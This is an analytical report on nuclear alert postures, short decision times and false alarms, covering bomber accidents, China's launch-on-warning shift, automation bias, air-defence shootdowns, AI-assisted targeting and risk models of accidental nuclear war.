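On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker near the Spanish village of Palomares, killing seven crew members. The conventional explosives in two of the B-52's four hydrogen bombs went off when they hit the ground, scattering radioactive material. There was no nuclear explosion, but clean-up crews shipped 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to the United States. Strategic Air Command's history calls the flight a training mission, but since 1961 Washington had required the command to describe airborne alert in public as "airborne indoctrination training".

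Two years later, on 21 January 1968, another B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule air base in Greenland. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Greenland* (2025) reports that the crash spread plutonium across miles of ice and caused a political crisis in Denmark, whose government had a policy against nuclear weapons on its territory.

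The bomber at Thule was part of the warning system. As *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026) explains, Soviet missiles bound for North America would have passed over Greenland, where a large radar station was meant to detect them. If commanders lost contact with the station, they needed to know whether it had broken down or a Soviet bomb had destroyed it, and the crew circling overhead could tell them. The flight made a false alarm from a broken radio link less likely, but it created a daily risk of a crash with four bombs on board.

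The risk of an accident builds up because permanent alert never stops. Twelve bombers kept in the air all year would fly about 105,000 hours. At a hypothetical rate of one crash per 100,000 hours, the force would lose roughly one nuclear-armed aircraft a year, even without a crisis or a mistake by a political leader.

*The Broken Arrow Project* reports that a few days after Thule, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered nuclear weapons off the aircraft on airborne alert, and that the flights later ended. SAC's historians maintain that the two accidents alone would not have ended the programme. Its costs had grown too high, and missiles that could survive an attack had made it less necessary.

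### Why the bombers stood down

By 1990 the ground alert requirement had shrunk to 53 bombers. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered the remaining bombers off alert, and by the next afternoon crews at twelve bases had begun unloading about 40 of them. His reason was political, since after the failed coup in Moscow that August he no longer considered a surprise Soviet invasion of Western Europe a realistic threat. Strategic Air Command could still return the bombers to alert within 24 hours, a plan that makes sense only if one expects at least a day's warning.

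In September 1991, the United States took its bombers and the 450 Minuteman II missiles due for retirement off alert. Missiles were as fast as before, but the United States now thought an attack without a long and visible crisis first was less likely. It still kept 500 newer missiles on alert.

A related decision a year earlier shows that better warning can help end a continuous alert. From February 1961, Strategic Air Command (SAC) always kept a general in the air aboard a flying command post. When General John Chain proposed ending the continuous flights in 1989, defence leaders refused because they thought it would send Moscow the wrong signal. They agreed in 1990. SAC attributes the change to a smaller threat, pressure on budgets and growing confidence in attack warning. The first refusal also suggests why an alert can continue after it is no longer needed: ending it sends the opponent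 a message, and everyone in a defence ministry rarely wants to send that message at the same time.

### China's early warning counterstrike

China long kept a small nuclear force at low readiness and relied on hiding enough of it to retaliate after an attack, but that may now be changing. *The Pentagon's New China Report* (Erickson, 2025) highlights the US Defense Department's December 2025 findings that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch, and that a warning can reach a command centre in three to four minutes. The Pentagon also believes that China has loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles, and that in December 2024 it practised launching several missiles in quick succession. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) quotes the Pentagon as saying that the loaded silos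 are "very likely intended to support" early warning counterstrike.

If the four minutes start when the missile is launched, a 30-minute flight leaves 26 minutes to assess the warning, decide and launch a response. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, cites nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen's estimate that such a posture would allow only a couple of minutes for deliberation.

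A missile in a silo is on high alert only if it carries a warhead. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 620 warheads and keeps nearly all of them apart from their launchers. They searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no sign of widespread loading at the three new silo fields, though they note that the images could have missed it. They also doubt that President Xi Jinping, who has removed successive missile commanders for corruption, would give the missile force warheads in normal times.

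In the model, fitting the warheads is part of *P*. As long as fitting them takes hours, a warning that arrives in four minutes cannot lead to a launch before impact. Cheng cites an estimate that 24 warheads are already fitted to missiles, which would allow a launch-ready force much smaller than the American one.

Kristensen and colleagues also question whether China needs to be on alert in peacetime. A nuclear attack would probably follow weeks of tension or conventional war, giving China time to fit warheads to its missiles. Its mobile launchers are also in tunnels across vast mountain areas, so no attacker could be sure of destroying them all. China officially describes its peacetime alert as "moderate" and says the Central Military Commission would raise it under a nuclear threat.

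Other analysts put more weight on how China's posture is changing. Cheng concludes that China is likely adopting early warning counterstrike, citing its new radars and satellites and Chinese military writings. A 2013 textbook from China's Academy of Military Science already described launching after the enemy had fired but before its warheads exploded. In *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, Logan and Saunders (2025) find that China has the warning systems, quick-launch forces and command arrangements for a rudimentary version, but does not appear to have made the shift. These judgements are compatible because China has built most of what it would need for a permanent high alert, but the public evidence does not show that it keeps its warheads on the missiles.

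### Chinese hopes for AI as a safeguard

A country that launches on warning needs a way to avoid launching on a false alarm. The United States waits for a second kind of sensor, normally radar, to confirm a satellite's warning. This rule is called *dual phenomenology*.

Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that China probably has no firm rule of this kind, although it has built both types of sensor. They found a preference in the Chinese technical literature for *sensor fusion*, in which software combines readings from many sensors into one assessment. Some Chinese analysts hope AI will distinguish real alarms from false ones, giving leaders more time to decide.

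Fusion can smooth out errors in a single sensor and keep working if one fails, but it can also hide a disagreement between sensors. Suppose the software reports an attack with 95% confidence. The satellite and the radar may both have detected missiles, or the satellite may have produced a signal strong enough to outweigh a blank radar screen. An officer who sees only the software's conclusion cannot tell which, even though the blank screen would be a reason to wait under the American rule.

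The evidence suggests but does not prove that China puts speed first. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, whose writers worried mainly about missing a real attack, and an official who was praised for removing security steps that slowed down command. They also found that a writer in the armed forces' newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation, and that Xi agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Richter and Tom acknowledge that they cannot be highly confident about procedures this secret. Engineers who publish on sensor fusion may not know what rule the leadership follows, or be allowed to write about it.

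### How much of today's alert comes from AI?

Hardly any of the nuclear alert is a response to faster AI. American crews have stood alert since 1957, and the stated reasons for continuing concern missiles. NTI quotes the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the US government considered lowering the alert rates of its missiles and submarines. The government decided against it because an adversary might be tempted to attack before the forces had finished returning to alert, an argument that doesn't depend on machine learning.

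China's shift also has older and simpler causes. The textbook passage dates from 2013, and construction of the silo fields began in 2020. Cheng's survey of analysts' explanations for the build-up includes American missile defences, a possible war over Taiwan, Xi's ambitions and Chinese domestic politics, but not AI. The 90-second detection time depends mainly on infrared satellites, and American satellites did much the same without modern AI.

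The events of 1991 help separate the other two causes, politics and flight time. The bombers came off alert because relations had improved, but most of the missiles stayed on alert. Politics seems to determine how likely a surprise attack looks, and flight time determines how ready a force must be if its government wants to launch before the attack lands. So far, AI has not changed either very much.

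AI could matter more in future, in at least two ways. China can leave its warheads in storage partly because an attacker cannot find all the launchers in their tunnels. If AI made that search much easier, China would have less reason to stay off alert. Confidence in AI could also make launch on warning look safe enough to adopt, even if the software were no better than the two-sensor rule. In computer networks, where attacks already run at machine speed, AI is probably a bigger reason for keeping staff on duty around the clock.

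### Could AI allow forces to stand down?

In the same model, AI can also reduce alert by increasing *W*. In the bomber wing example, *P* is six hours and *W* has fallen to two. If software that reads satellite images detected the opponent's preparations six hours earlier, *W* would be eight hours and the crews could go home. Power had roughly this in mind for airborne alert, which TIME reported would last until the United States had a reliable missile-warning system.

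Warning software cannot give early notice of an attack by missiles that are always ready, because there are no preparations to detect. A commander also has to trust the warning enough to send the crews home. Even if it came in time in 19 cases out of 20, a cautious planner would still prepare for the one case in which it didn't.

Sensitive warning systems would also put forces on alert more often. Suppose a force that has given up permanent alert receives 20 warnings a year and responds to each with three days of alert. It spends 60 days a year on alert instead of 365, less than a fifth as long. But its opponent sees it raise its readiness 20 times a year and may not know why. A permanent alert costs more but gives the opponent fewer sudden changes to interpret.

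Dennis Phua develops this concern in *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary published by RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. Leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to decide what an event means. Earlier warnings from AI may therefore lead them to raise readiness while they still cannot tell an exercise from preparations for war, and the opponent may mistake the precaution for preparation to attack. Phua presents no measurements, and he accepts that earlier warning can also reduce surprise. He proposes that leaders ask, before acting on a warning, whether the opponent will see the response and whether it can be reversed. Quietly recalling crews to their base, for example, would be harder to see and easier to reverse than dispersing bombers to civilian airfields.

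## How well do people judge when time is short and alert is constant?

People judge worse when they are tired, when earlier alarms have proved false, and when their options do not include waiting. The added effect of a short deadline is less clear, because the best-known experiment on nuclear decisions appears to have given every participant the same deadline.

People on permanent alert watch for hours or years while nothing happens, and may then have minutes to judge something that does happen.

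### Long watches and false alerts

The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied long watches for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s because radar operators on patrol were missing submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps and pressed a key whenever it took an occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and roughly a quarter after that. When Mackworth alternated half-hour watches with half-hour breaks, the decline largely disappeared.

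A second watcher helps only if the two people's lapses don't coincide. If each misses a quarter of the signals independently, the pair misses one in sixteen (¼ × ¼). But two people at the end of the same night shift are probably both tired. Staffing another post around the clock also takes about five more people. Mackworth's percentages don't apply directly to missile warning, because his volunteers saw a signal every few minutes, while a warning officer may go a whole career without seeing a real attack.

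Lack of sleep makes this worse. In 1997 Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid kept 40 people awake for 28 hours and gave them alcohol in a separate session. After 17 hours awake, their hand-eye coordination was as poor as with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for driving in many countries. After 24 hours it was as poor as with a level of about 0.10%. In a 2021 audit that followed two ship collisions in which 17 American sailors died, the US Government Accountability Office estimated from a survey that two-thirds of Navy fleet officers slept five hours a day or less.

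False alerts can change how people respond even when they are rested. James Bliss and colleagues gave students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most students responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true, so those with the least reliable alarm also ignored most of the real emergencies. But a later study of American air traffic controllers found that nearly half of their collision alerts were false, and that this did not make them neglect the true ones. The controllers could usually check an alert by looking at the aircraft on their own screens. An officer with no independent way to check an alert is in a weaker position.

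Governments can also take warnings less seriously after false alarms. In spring 1973 Israel raised its readiness at considerable cost after warnings of an Egyptian attack that did not come. That October, Israeli military intelligence interpreted a new Egyptian build-up as an exercise until just before the war began. Historians disagree about how much the earlier alarm contributed to this misjudgment. If AI warning software puts a force on alert 20 times a year without an attack, its commanders may take the next warning less seriously.

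### The Nuclear Biscuit

The Nuclear Biscuit, named after the card that carries the US president's launch codes, is a virtual-reality simulation in which the player is the president during a reported missile attack. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a physicist at the University of Hamburg, built it to test deterrence's assumption that leaders can rationally weigh costs and benefits. Weiner (2020) explains in *Virtual Reality and Nuclear Crisis Decision Making* that research on decisions under stress suggests leaders often rely on emotion and mental shortcuts instead.

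Borger (2021), in *'15 minutes to save the world'*, describes playing a simulation of a nuclear crisis. A siren interrupts a quiet day in the Oval Office, and an officer leads the president to an underground room. Sensors have detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, probably aimed at American missile silos and likely to kill two million people. A general warns that the United States will lose all its land-based missiles unless the president decides before a countdown clock reaches zero. An aide presents three options, which would kill between 5 and 15 million, 10 and 25 million, or 30 and 45 million Russians.

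Borger found it hard to take in the details. The siren sounded for several minutes before Borger remembered that a president could order someone to turn it off. The national security adviser was stuck in traffic, and nobody could rule out a cyberattack on the warning system. Borger eventually rejected all three options and ordered a strike only after the first missiles had landed, confirming the attack.

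Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. The Financial Times reported that 90% of 79 participants launched. Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a summary of an interview with Weiner, puts the share at two-thirds. With 79 participants, those shares would be about 71 and 53 launches. The two figures may cover different groups or count different things as a launch. Borger's order, for example, counts if a launch means any nuclear retaliation, but not if it means only firing on warning.

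*Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) is a public archive deposit of transcripts from the sessions and interviews, with release set for December 2025. Other researchers could use the transcripts to count the choices again. The deposit lists no related publication that would settle which percentage is right. Both percentages are consistent with Kütt's remark to Borger in 2021 that most people had picked an escalatory option and very few had decided not to respond.

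But neither figure shows that less time causes more launches. Borger describes a 15-minute window and Riles mentions seven or eight minutes, but neither they nor the project's own descriptions mention giving some players more time than others. Players with an hour to decide might have launched just as often, because the siren, the general's warning and the three options on the desk could each have pushed them towards a strike. Weiner also suspected that some people chose an option to end the experience. If so, stress explains their choices better than the length of the deadline does.

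The idea that more time improves judgement still rests mostly on theory and on laboratory work outside nuclear policy. *Psychology and the Fragility of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) formalises this idea in a model where stress, bias and sensitivity to loss increase errors and more decision time reduces them. Testing the model would require running the same crisis with different deadlines.

### How the list of options changes the choice

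Weiner tested how people choose when a menu of strikes, like the three in The Nuclear Biscuit, also includes not launching. In the survey experiment, described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, some people saw only strike options with different death tolls, and others also saw an explicit option not to launch. More people declined to launch when they saw that option, and those who switched would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties. A president can always refuse to launch, but Weiner concludes that people under pressure may not think of it unless someone tells them.

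Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente add in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* that most people chose some form of retaliation when the no-launch option was missing, even if it made them deeply uneasy. Neither account gives percentages, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

Adding a worse option can make people more willing to accept a nuclear strike. Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, surveyed 2,957 American adults about an imaginary war with Iran. People first chose between continuing a ground war and a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians, depending on their group. Later they chose among the ground war and both strikes. Some people who had first rejected a nuclear strike accepted the smaller one, because it looked like the lesser evil. Marketing researchers call this the decoy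 effect. The three-way choice always came second, so some of the change may have come from being asked again.

The scenario comes from a 2017 survey by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, in which the death toll had a surprisingly weak effect on support for a strike. About 56% of participants approved a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% approved one that would kill 2 million.

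The effect of the menu appeared in these surveys even though respondents faced no alarm or countdown, which suggests that giving leaders more time would not remove it. The effect also matters for AI that drafts courses of action. If software offers a commander ten plans in eight seconds and all ten are attacks, the commander has more options than before but may be less likely to consider waiting. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could also amplify people's blind spots and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

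### Trusting software too much or too little

The opposite of automation bias is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured both among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

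Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with ten or seven seconds to judge each aircraft, and some of these rounds hid part of the plane. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, then offered an answer. The answer was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their first judgement.

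Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right, the public followed a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. When the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the source had been thoroughly tested, while testing made virtually no difference to how often the public changed theirs.

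People appeared to reject correct advice much more often, in 45.1% of rounds for the public and 44.4% for the cadets. But only about half the rounds offered correct advice, so these figures would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct answers. That rate is hard to believe as a measure of distrust, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from ordinary confidence in one's first answer. Their result on automation bias is more reliable.

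Even that result does little to explain why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, but after they controlled for which group a person belonged to, background in AI did not predict automation bias. The cadets were volunteers, took the test three years later than the public and had identified more aircraft correctly in practice. They were also students, so their results may not apply to officers at the end of a night shift. Kahn and colleagues did not test whether people miss a threat because the software stays silent, or report a separate effect of having seven seconds instead of ten.

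People may also trust real systems more readily than an adviser that is wrong half the time. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. This resembles Mackworth's problem, since someone who checks hundreds of correct outputs is watching for a rare error.

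### Three cases from air defence

Air-defence crews have long worked with fast automation and short deadlines. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's inquiry found that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time. Its crew had received warnings of possible attacks and knew that Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark a year earlier, when that ship failed to defend itself.

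Crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and sending a military identification code. The records of the ship's automated combat system, Aegis, showed that it was climbing and sending a civilian code. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion, because the crew rejected a correct output. That reading may overstate how well Aegis presented its data. The data were right, but the displays did not make the climb obvious, and the captain relied on what people reported aloud. Investigators thought that stress had led the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. The commander of a nearby frigate, who had about the same few minutes to decide, judged that the aircraft was not a threat.

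During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews trusted their system too much. One crew shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both people aboard. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. A British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms, and their battery had no working data link to its headquarters.

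Days later, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the radar for an enemy's and destroyed it. On 2 April, a Patriot battery fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to later accounts, an officer had ordered the launchers made ready, and the system then fired by itself because it was in auto-fire mode.

High alert for Iraqi missiles made these errors more likely because friendly aircraft far outnumbered the missiles. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, counted nine Patriot engagements with Iraqi ballistic missiles during a campaign of about 41,000 allied flights. If the software had misidentified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The board also criticised training that taught operators to trust the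 software.

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after take-off from Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. An Iranian commander said the unit was on the highest level of alert, had received reports of incoming cruise missiles and had ten seconds to decide. According to Iran's investigators, the crew had moved the launcher without realigning it, so the airliner appeared to be flying in the wrong direction. The operator could not reach the command centre and fired without permission. On this account, automation gave the operator false information, but a person classified the target and chose to fire. A Canadian government team found no evidence of premeditation, but criticised Iran's account as incomplete.

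More time would probably have helped in all three cases, and so would better links to people who knew more. Air traffic controllers knew that both airliners had taken off, and Tehran had not closed its airspace. Crews could not verify what they were seeing in the time they had, partly because they had no quick way to ask. These cases can't be used to estimate an error rate for air defence, because they are famous for going wrong. Waiting can also be deadly, as it was on the Stark.

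### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza?

Amoroso and colleagues cite an anonymous source who told +972 Magazine and Local Call about Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The source said that staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Another complaint was that there was "no time to delve deep into the target".

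At 20 seconds per person, one reviewer could approve 180 people an hour. The same reports allege that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with little or no connection to militant groups. Checking only the target's sex would not catch any man marked by mistake, however long it took.

Amoroso and colleagues also describe how blame could discourage staff from objecting. Staff who wrongly override the software are blamed personally, but if they accept bad advice, they can blame the software. When superiors also reward a high output of targets, staff could approve them too readily even if they had enough time.

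The Israeli military denied the allegations in April 2024, telling the Guardian that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, also consider the claim that operators had only seconds "likely incorrect". They interpret the results as reflecting how much confidence commanders required before a strike. If so, the people who set that threshold would be responsible, rather than hurried reviewers. Neither the military nor its critics have published review records that could settle the dispute.

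### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab. More than 170 people died, most of them children, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The building had once been part of a military base but had been converted to civilian use long before the strike. A preliminary CENTCOM assessment found that American intelligence maps did not show the conversion.

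As of May 2026, the evidence pointed to a failure to update those maps. Officials told the New York Times in March that the mistake was human error in wartime and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Klare calls AI's role unclear, but the same article refers to the school being added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the strike has not been shown to be an AI failure.

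A longer review might not have saved the school, because an analyst could study an outdated map for an hour and still see a military building. Recent satellite images or a check against local records might have revealed the school, and software could help with both. Speed would matter if it led staff to skip such checks, but the published findings do not show whether that happened.

### Can tested tools reduce human error?

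Defenders of military AI argue that unaided people also make fatal mistakes, and that a well-tested tool can prevent some of them. The Vincennes case supports this, since the ship's recorded data were more accurate than the crew's spoken reports. A system that the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014 also supports it. The system automatically pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, and has saved more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. In the DASH-3 planning experiment, the best software also produced far fewer unworkable plans than people did.

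A tool can reduce errors even if people trust it too much. Suppose that someone has to classify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the tool is wrong, *a* the share of its wrong answers that people accept, and *r* the share of its correct answers that they reject. The overall error rate is

*E* = *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *r*

If the tool is wrong in 2% of cases, and people accept two-thirds of its mistakes and reject 1% of its correct answers, their overall error rate is about 2.3%. For people who would be wrong 10% of the time without the tool, that is a large improvement despite strong automation bias. But if jamming or unfamiliar aircraft raise the tool's error rate to 20%, and people keep trusting it as before, their overall error rate rises to about 14%, which is worse than working without it.

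The argument for tested tools therefore depends on whether the tests resemble wartime conditions, including tired operators and an enemy who tries to deceive the software. It also depends on what commanders do with the time they gain. A headquarters that judges 100 targets a day with an error rate of 10% makes ten mistakes a day. If a better tool cuts the rate to 2.3% but the headquarters uses it to judge 1,000 targets a day, it makes 23 mistakes a day.

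## How does a false alarm become an attack?

For a false alarm to cause a nuclear attack, several things have to go wrong in a row. A sensor or computer reports missiles that do not exist, and nobody finds the mistake before the decision time runs out. A leader then believes the report, or fears it may be true, and orders a launch before anything has landed. No known false alarm has led to such an order. Officers usually found the mistake within minutes by checking data that the error had not affected.

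### The alarms of 1979 to 1995

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile strike. The same picture appeared at other American command posts. Missile crews received a preliminary warning and at least ten fighters took off, according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president on board. Data simulating an attack had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the raw satellite data and called the radar sites, and neither showed any missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says this took six minutes, while the National Security Archive says eight.

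At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. The warning had come from NORAD's computers. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, found that all the command posts dismissed the data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. A faulty chip had been writing 2s in place of zeros in a routine test message, which had the same format as a real warning. Three days later NORAD reran the system to find the fault, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

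Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported several missiles coming from the United States. It had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, found no fault in the equipment, but the satellite's visual picture did not confirm the launches. He also doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, so he reported a false alarm. Forden estimates that the episode probably lasted less than ten minutes.

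Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, considers the danger of the Petrov false alarm somewhat exaggerated, although popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The alarm had apparently already gone automatically to the General Staff, which received such alarms with some regularity, and there is no evidence that anyone there was considering acting on it.

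On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket, a Black Brant XII, to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it looked like a Trident, the missile carried by American submarines. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) show in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that a burnt-out stage trailed the rocket at about the distance of a Trident's discarded first stage, and that the nosecone came off at a similar height and speed. The rocket was flying away from Russia, but a single Trident on that path could have been meant to blind the radars with a nuclear explosion before a larger attack.

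Russian satellites almost certainly showed that no missiles had left American silos, but they could not rule out more Trident launches from submarines. Russian leaders reportedly tracked the Norwegian rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, a terminal for conferring with commanders. Podvig doubts this, partly because of evidence that officials showed Yeltsin how the briefcase worked the day after the launch.

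Of the four alarms, the one in 1995 left the least room for error. Forden and colleagues calculate that Tridents fired from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after radars first detected them. Verifying the alarm therefore took about as long as a real attack would have taken to arrive.

The time could be even shorter. On 3 October 1979 an American radar picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, an aide to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later wrote that he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

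In a better-known story, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 1980. A 3 a.m. call fits June better, since Forden writes that the November alarm began shortly before nine in the morning.

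### How many alarms outlast the decision time?

A simple model shows how the risk depends on time. Suppose that alarms arrive at a rate of *r* a year and that officers need *m* minutes on average to find out whether one is true. Suppose also that an open alarm is equally likely to be settled in the next minute however long it has already lasted. Verification times then follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution. If the decision time is *T* minutes, the number of alarms a year that are still unresolved when it runs out is

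*U* = *r* × exp(−*T*/*m*)

The numbers below are invented.

| Alarms a year (*r*) | Decision time (*T*) | Average verification time (*m*) | Unresolved alarms a year (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 0.027, or one in 37 years |
| 4 | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 0.33, or one in 3 years |
| 4 | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 0.027, or one in 37 years |
| 2 | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 0.16, or one in 6 years |

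Halving the decision time *T* makes unresolved alarms twelve times as frequent. Halving the verification time *m* as well returns them to their original frequency, because the share of alarms left unresolved depends on the ratio of *T* to *m*. Halving the number of alarms only halves the number left unresolved.

AI could shorten both the time a state has to decide how to respond and the time it needs to check an alarm. If the checking time shrinks by a larger factor than the decision time, the state could be safer than before, even though its opponents are faster.

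The formula probably understates the danger from difficult alarms. If verification takes two minutes on average, the formula implies that fewer than one alarm in a hundred would last ten minutes, yet the 1995 alarm did. Most alarms may be easy to dismiss and a few very hard, which a single average does not capture. An unresolved alarm also does not have to lead to an attack, because a leader can still decide to wait.

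### Two estimates of the risk

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled the American warning process and used NORAD's records of false alarms. They concluded that if a superpower adopted launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about 50% of the time during a lengthy crisis. In these models, launch on warning requires a report of missiles from only one type of sensor, either satellites or radars, while the stricter policy of launch under attack requires reports from both. Marsh (1985), in *The probability of accidental nuclear war*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, also found accidental war significantly more likely under launch on warning.

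Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated the risk per year instead of per crisis. They used a fault tree, a diagram from nuclear power safety that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Their tree starts with three kinds of false warning:

- an alarm serious enough for officers to call in senior commanders;
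- a lesser alarm that remains unresolved past the decision time during a crisis;
- a terrorist nuclear attack that resembles an attack by the other country.

Each leads to war only if officers pass it up to the country's leader and the leader orders a launch.

Barrett and colleagues estimated the frequency of alarms from American records for 1977 to 1983 and assumed that Russia's alarms were similar. In those years, American officers held between 43 and 255 conferences a year about possible missile attacks, and either none or two a year reached senior commanders. Barrett and colleagues took one US-Russian crisis in 50 years as the most likely rate and assumed that a crisis would last between 13 and 30 days. They then ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from its range.

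The average result was a 2% chance per year that one country would launch because of a false warning. The median was 0.9%, and nine-tenths of the results fell between 0.02% and 7%. When Barrett and colleagues assumed that leaders would never believe a warning outside a crisis, the average fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

Part of this wide range arises because nobody knows how likely a leader would be to launch after a serious false warning. For crises, Barrett and colleagues had no past case, so they treated every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The resulting average of 50% reflects that lack of evidence, not how leaders behave. For calmer times they had one case, the 1995 rocket, in which Russia did not launch. From that case, their method gives an average of one in three. If Podvig is right that Yeltsin may never have used the briefcase that day, the case arguably should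 not count, and the same method would raise the average to one in two. The estimate is a weak guide to what leaders would do, because it rises when a near miss turns out to have been less serious.

Podvig's account of Soviet procedure suggests that the true chance was much lower, at least in Moscow. After a warning, leaders could issue a preliminary command that allowed the communication system to carry a launch order. They would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before giving that order. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has mentioned using nuclear weapons in response to reliable data on a missile launch, but Podvig thinks the basic procedure has probably stayed the same. A state that moves towards launch on warning, as China may be doing, gives up some of the protection that waiting provides.

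### Why the estimates differ

The 50% and 2% estimates measure different risks. Wallace and colleagues assumed that a long crisis was already under way and estimated the chance of a severe false alarm. Barrett and colleagues also included the chance of a crisis and the chance that a leader would launch. If a crisis has a 2% chance of starting in a given year, half of all crises produce a severe false alarm, and leaders launch in half of those cases, the annual risk of a launch caused by a false alarm is 0.5% (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5). That is between the median and the average that Barrett and colleagues found for crises alone.

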